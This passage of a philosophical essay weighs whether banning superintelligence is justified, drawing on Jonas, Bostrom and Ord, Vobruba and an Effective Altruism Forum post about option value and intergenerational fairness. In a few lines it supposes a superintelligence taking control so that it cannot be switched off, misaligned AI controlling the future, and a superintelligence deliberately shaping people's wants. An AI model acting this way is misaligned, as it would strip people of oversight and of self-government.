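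The condition is harder to apply to people who don't exist yet. The minorities Vobruba describes can protest or secede, which gives a majority practical reasons to respect them, but unborn people can do neither. Offe pointed out that the living will at most meet their great-grandchildren and need not fear reproach from anyone born later. Andrae suggests imagining a vote in which all living and future generations take part. This is a useful reminder of who is missing, but nobody knows how future generations would vote.

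If each generation can reject superintelligence but a single approval is permanent, the choice stays open only until one generation approves. Suppose ten generations vote in turn and each has a 10% chance of approving. There is then a 65% chance that at least one will, which would override the votes of all the generations that refused. Vobruba noticed the same asymmetry in European integration, where politicians treated a vote against a further step as provisional and a vote in favour as final. He calls this "almost absurd", because people most need to be able to reverse decisions that large. The European Union later adopted an exit clause, which Britain used, but nobody could use one against a superintelligence that had taken control.

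Taken strictly, a right of every generation to decide would forbid any generation to build an uncontrollable superintelligence, which would make the repealable ban permanent. A defender can avoid this by narrowing the right so that it only forbids a generation to take the choice away from the next. A generation could then build superintelligence only if it could show that people would still be able to govern themselves and switch the system off afterwards. Germany's constitution has a similar rule. It allows amendments by a two-thirds majority but puts human dignity and the basic principles of democracy beyond amendment, so that no majority can take away later majorities' power to decide. A ban with this kind of exit condition satisfies the reversibility requirement, but the requirement can't justify banning superintelligence that people could control.

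### Jonas and the stake nobody may wager

Jonas took a harder line in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He thought modern technology had made the effects of human action so large and lasting that older ethics, which dealt mostly with people living at the same time, no longer covered them.

Jonas starts from the observation that all action involves some gambling. People may gamble with what is theirs, and because their lives are connected, they can't avoid gambling a little with what belongs to others. But nobody may stake everything that others have, except to prevent an extreme evil. He had in mind a statesman who risks the nation's existence in war because surrender would be worse. The hope of a better life never justifies such a stake, because people can live without the greatest good. Jonas allowed no exception when the stake is the existence of humanity,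 which he thought has no right to suicide even if an individual perhaps does.

Jonas held that the living have a duty to ensure that there continue to be human beings who can take responsibility for what they do. He derived his principle from this duty rather than from the rights of future people, since people who don't exist can't claim anything. The principle therefore protects the existence of people who can choose, whether or not they choose well.

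It also answers Bostrom's comparison of building superintelligence with risky heart surgery. A patient risks only their own life, while a company that builds superintelligence risks the lives of people who refused to take that chance. And although each patient will die without some cure, humanity won't, because new people are born.

The word "never" is hard to apply, however, because a ban wouldn't remove the risk of extinction. A world without superintelligence still faces nuclear war and engineered pathogens. If Jonas's principle forbids any chance of extinction, it forbids both banning and building. If it means choosing the path with the smaller chance, it comes close to the timing rule for humanity as a whole, which in the earlier example allowed a launch once the danger had fallen to about 1%. Jonas adds the restriction that protection against extinction may count in favour of building,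 but longer and richer lives may not.

Most critics will disagree with him about that restriction. A cure for someone dying of cancer is more than an improvement on an acceptable life, and it seems harsh to put it in the same class as a faster car.

### Later people may choose worse, or be unable to choose

People sometimes defend preventing human extinction with the same argument that supporters use for a ban. The future might not be good, they say, but if humanity survives, later generations can still choose extinction, whereas extinction cannot be undone. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, replies that the option would be missing in exactly the futures where it was needed. People in a terrible world would be unlikely to have the power or the goodwill to choose extinction, and if they had both, their world would probably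 not be terrible.

The post collects similar arguments by others. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that a future contains option value only if its people are better informed and less selfish than we are, and that such people would probably do well whatever they had inherited. Lukas Gloor thinks most of the expected suffering comes from cases where events pass a point of no return, and little from careful decisions. Gloor still grants that option value strengthens the case for preventing extinction, though not overwhelmingly.

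The post is about extinction, and one commenter worried that readers would take it as an argument against keeping options open in general. Its argument also applies to a ban, with one change. A ban preserves an option to start something, and people would need that option most if life without superintelligence went badly, for instance through a long economic decline or a run of engineered plagues. But a society in that condition might be too poor to build superintelligence or too badly governed to build it safely. In the worked example, waiting was worth 84 points and building now 80. A 5% chance that the waiting world collapsed into something worth nothing, where nobody could build superintelligence, would reduce the value of waiting to 79.8, slightly less than building now.

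The same reasoning counts more heavily against building. Brauner and Grosse-Holz worry most about futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI. People living under such a system would have no options left.

One of the post's commenters raises a different worry, that a careful future might still be awful. The commenter argues that keeping options open works best when the same person will later use them. Humanity is a different agent from the commenter, and however long it reflects, it might accept enormous suffering for some great good or punish outsiders harshly. The commenter compares this to machines set on turning the universe into paperclips pausing to consider whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

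These objections most weaken the argument from doubt about values. The long reflection requires people who are secure, patient and willing to change their minds, and Gloor doubts that this is even the most likely outcome. The objections only partly weaken the argument from better knowledge, because later people would almost certainly learn something about AI, though they might use it badly. They barely affect the argument from the right to decide, because people don't lose the right to govern themselves just because they may govern badly. But the right doesn't help people who can't exercise it, and a tyrant who lifts the ban isn't exercising it on their behalf.

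### Growing up under a ban

Because people raised under a ban can't have superintelligence, they might come to believe that no decent society would want it. Attitudes to whaling hardened while the whaling ban was in force. If attitudes to superintelligence hardened too, governments might keep the ban even after building it had become safe, with everyone's sincere support.

Opponents can fairly say that later generations' agreement with a ban would be an effect of the ban and could not justify it. But every generation's wants are shaped by the world it grows up in. People today have grown up expecting to die at around 80, and may have talked themselves into thinking this is fitting. A superintelligence would shape the wants of people raised alongside it, possibly on purpose and with far more skill than any government has. A ban would probably distort people's wishes less, provided they could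 hear the case for lifting it.

That condition affects how governments enforce a ban. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research. A rule against publishing dangerous methods need not stop anyone from writing about what superintelligence could do for the sick, but a rule against advocating repeal would. The regular renewal votes that MacAskill recommends for new laws would also help, because each vote gives somebody a reason to make the case for repeal again.

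If a ban made people lose interest in superintelligence, they could still learn whether it is dangerous, so the argument from better knowledge would remain fairly strong. They would also keep the right to decide, provided debate stayed free. A generation that hears both sides and says no has used that right, even if earlier generations would have been disappointed. The argument from doubt about our values is again weakened the most, because it relies on later people reflecting more widely than we can, and a ban would have narrowed what they thought worth wanting.

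### Who pays for waiting

If a government bans superintelligence for twenty years, the knowledge gained will benefit those still alive at the end, who will include nearly everyone now aged 20 but very few people now aged 85. Bostrom concludes that an earlier launch is in the interest of the old and the sick than is in the interest of the young and healthy. The same is true of people whose lives are poor or miserable, who have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Old people may still prefer a later launch, because they think AI more dangerous than he does or care more about their grandchildren than about themselves. He expects concern for family to roughly cancel out, since the young also love their parents.

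Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this weighting probably makes the best launch date earlier, although some ways of measuring who is worse off favor a later one. He notes that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, who might seem able to wait longer, so the gap is smaller when measured in average years left to live, but people in poor countries still have fewer.

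Whether the old count as worse off than the young depends on the measure. They are badly off because they have few years left. They have also already lived longer, which might seem to weaken their claim, and Bostrom tests this idea with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have the same genetic disease and will both die at 30, unless one of them gets the only dose of a treatment that would let its recipient live to 50. It seems wrong that the ten-year-old should have the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far. Bostrom thinks total lifespan is a better measure. By that measure too, the old in rich countries are generally worse off, because today's children can expect to gain from decades of medical progress.

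The most serious rival is the view that about seventy years make a full life and further years add nothing to it. On that view, the old have had their share and a failed launch of superintelligence could deprive the young of theirs, so the best launch date is much later. Bostrom suspects that people find this plausible because old age now comes with illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that they did not regard their extra time as worthless.

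The theory of majority rule also supports the old here. Vobruba argues that a minority is unlikely to accept a decision that touches its existence but matters only slightly to the majority, which is why democracies keep some questions away from the vote. A healthy majority that votes for a long ban comes close to imposing such a decision on the dying. The comparison isn't exact, because a failed launch would kill the majority too, but only the majority has time to wait for better odds.

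The better knowledge gained by waiting may still make a ban better in total, but that doesn't justify the ban to people who would die during it, because the benefit goes to others. When a city builds a road through one family's house for the benefit of other people, it normally compensates the family. Governments could do something similar by spending far more on medicine during a ban and exempting narrow AI systems that search for drugs. This would reduce the harm to the dying but not remove it.

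The objection that some people alive now would die because of a ban weakens the argument that later generations have a right to decide more than it weakens the other arguments for leaving them the choice. People alive now are a generation too, and if those who will live with a decision deserve a say in it, so do those who will die because of it. Supporters of a ban can reply only that building superintelligence takes the choice from everyone who comes later, while a ban takes it from some people alive now. That is a good reply, but it depends on comparing numbers of people, so it is no longer purely about rights.

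Doubt about values is a slightly stronger reason to leave the choice to later generations, because nobody would want to stake everything on a mistaken ideal. Still, it is a lot to ask someone with two years to live to wait while philosophers reflect for centuries. Those who favour building can add that a safe superintelligence would let today's people live to take part in the reflection. They would need to show that the system, or whoever controlled it, would let the reflection happen.

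### Is a ban just a preference for things as they are?

People tend to prefer what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with very reliable service and some with unreliable service. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second preferred the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% of either group preferred the other's. At least some of these customers probably judged an option better because it was theirs, an error known as status quo bias. People who want to ban superintelligence may be making the same error about a world without it.

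Bostrom and Ord argue that someone who thinks both raising and lowering some quantity would be bad should explain why the present amount is about right, since few of the possible amounts can be. Without an explanation, we should suspect status quo bias. They were writing about human intelligence, which many people opposed raising although hardly anyone wanted to lower it.

For a ban, the check applies to the ability of the most capable AI that governments allow. Supporters of a ban think that raising it to superintelligence would be bad. Some of them would also say that lowering it to the 2020 level would be good, and they pass the check without further argument. Supporters of the MIRI draft, which keeps existing AI in use, would mostly disagree, so they need to explain why they favor neither change.

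Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that could work in principle:

- *Evolution has already found the best value.* This may hold for the size of the human heart, but no such process has set the present level of AI.
- *Changing would cost too much.* Superintelligence might throw very many people out of work, but that is a one-off cost to set against a lasting benefit.
- *Only people who already exist count.* This favours building, at least on Bostrom's later figures for life expectancy.
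- *Change is risky.* This is the explanation that supporters of a ban actually give.

Bostrom and Ord accept risk as a reason against a change only if the expected harm exceeds the expected gain, and they warn that harms are easier to picture than gains. A tribe of early hominids debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen music or poetry. With superintelligence, though, the feared harm is that everyone dies, so the dispute is about how likely that is and how good the alternative would be. Someone who puts the danger at 20% and rates a world without superintelligence at a fifth of the best outcome can justify a short wait for better information, but not permanently refusing to build it.

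Bostrom and Ord note that their check is less decisive for very large changes, because it is no great coincidence if the best value lies somewhere inside a wide interval. AI systems could become much more useful than today's without reaching superintelligence, so a supporter of a ban who would allow such systems does not have to claim that today's level is perfect.

The check can also be used against the other side if it is applied to the date on which superintelligence arrives instead of its level. Anyone who thinks that both delaying and hurrying it would be bad has to explain why competition between a few companies happens to produce the right date. This objection doesn't apply to Bostrom, because he would sometimes speed up the early stages. Part of the difficulty is that the status quo can mean either the present state of the world or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. A ban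 preserves the first and disrupts the second, so a bias towards the status quo could lead people to support or oppose one.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a stronger version, the double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe gene therapy can raise it by just enough to compensate. Most people would take the therapy. Years later the poison clears, and intelligence is about to rise above its old level. Few people would put poison back in the water to stop it. Bostrom and Ord argue that this is a strong reason to think the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

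A version of the test for superintelligence might start with a new disease that doubles everyone's yearly chance of dying. People build a superintelligence that can offset it, accepting a 10% risk of extinction, and they survive. The disease then dies out. Hardly anyone would switch off a superintelligence that was working well, which seems to show that building it would have been right even without the disease. But the gene therapy in the original story was safe, whereas the superintelligence was dangerous at launch. By the time people decide whether to keep it, the 10% risk has passed, so their decision doesn't reflect the risk that made building it controversial. Many people would also have refused to build it even with the disease, so the test doesn't apply to them.

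Of the three reasons for leaving the choice open, better knowledge passes the check most easily. It is a form of the argument from risk, and it would give people who already had a safe superintelligence the same reason not to destroy it beyond recovery. The check barely applies to the right to decide. Bostrom and Ord say that it deals with consequences and cannot fully address other kinds of moral constraints. Doubt about values passes only if people apply it evenly. Someone unsure what a good future looks like should be just as unsure that the present human condition, with its lifespan of about eighty years, is worth preserving.
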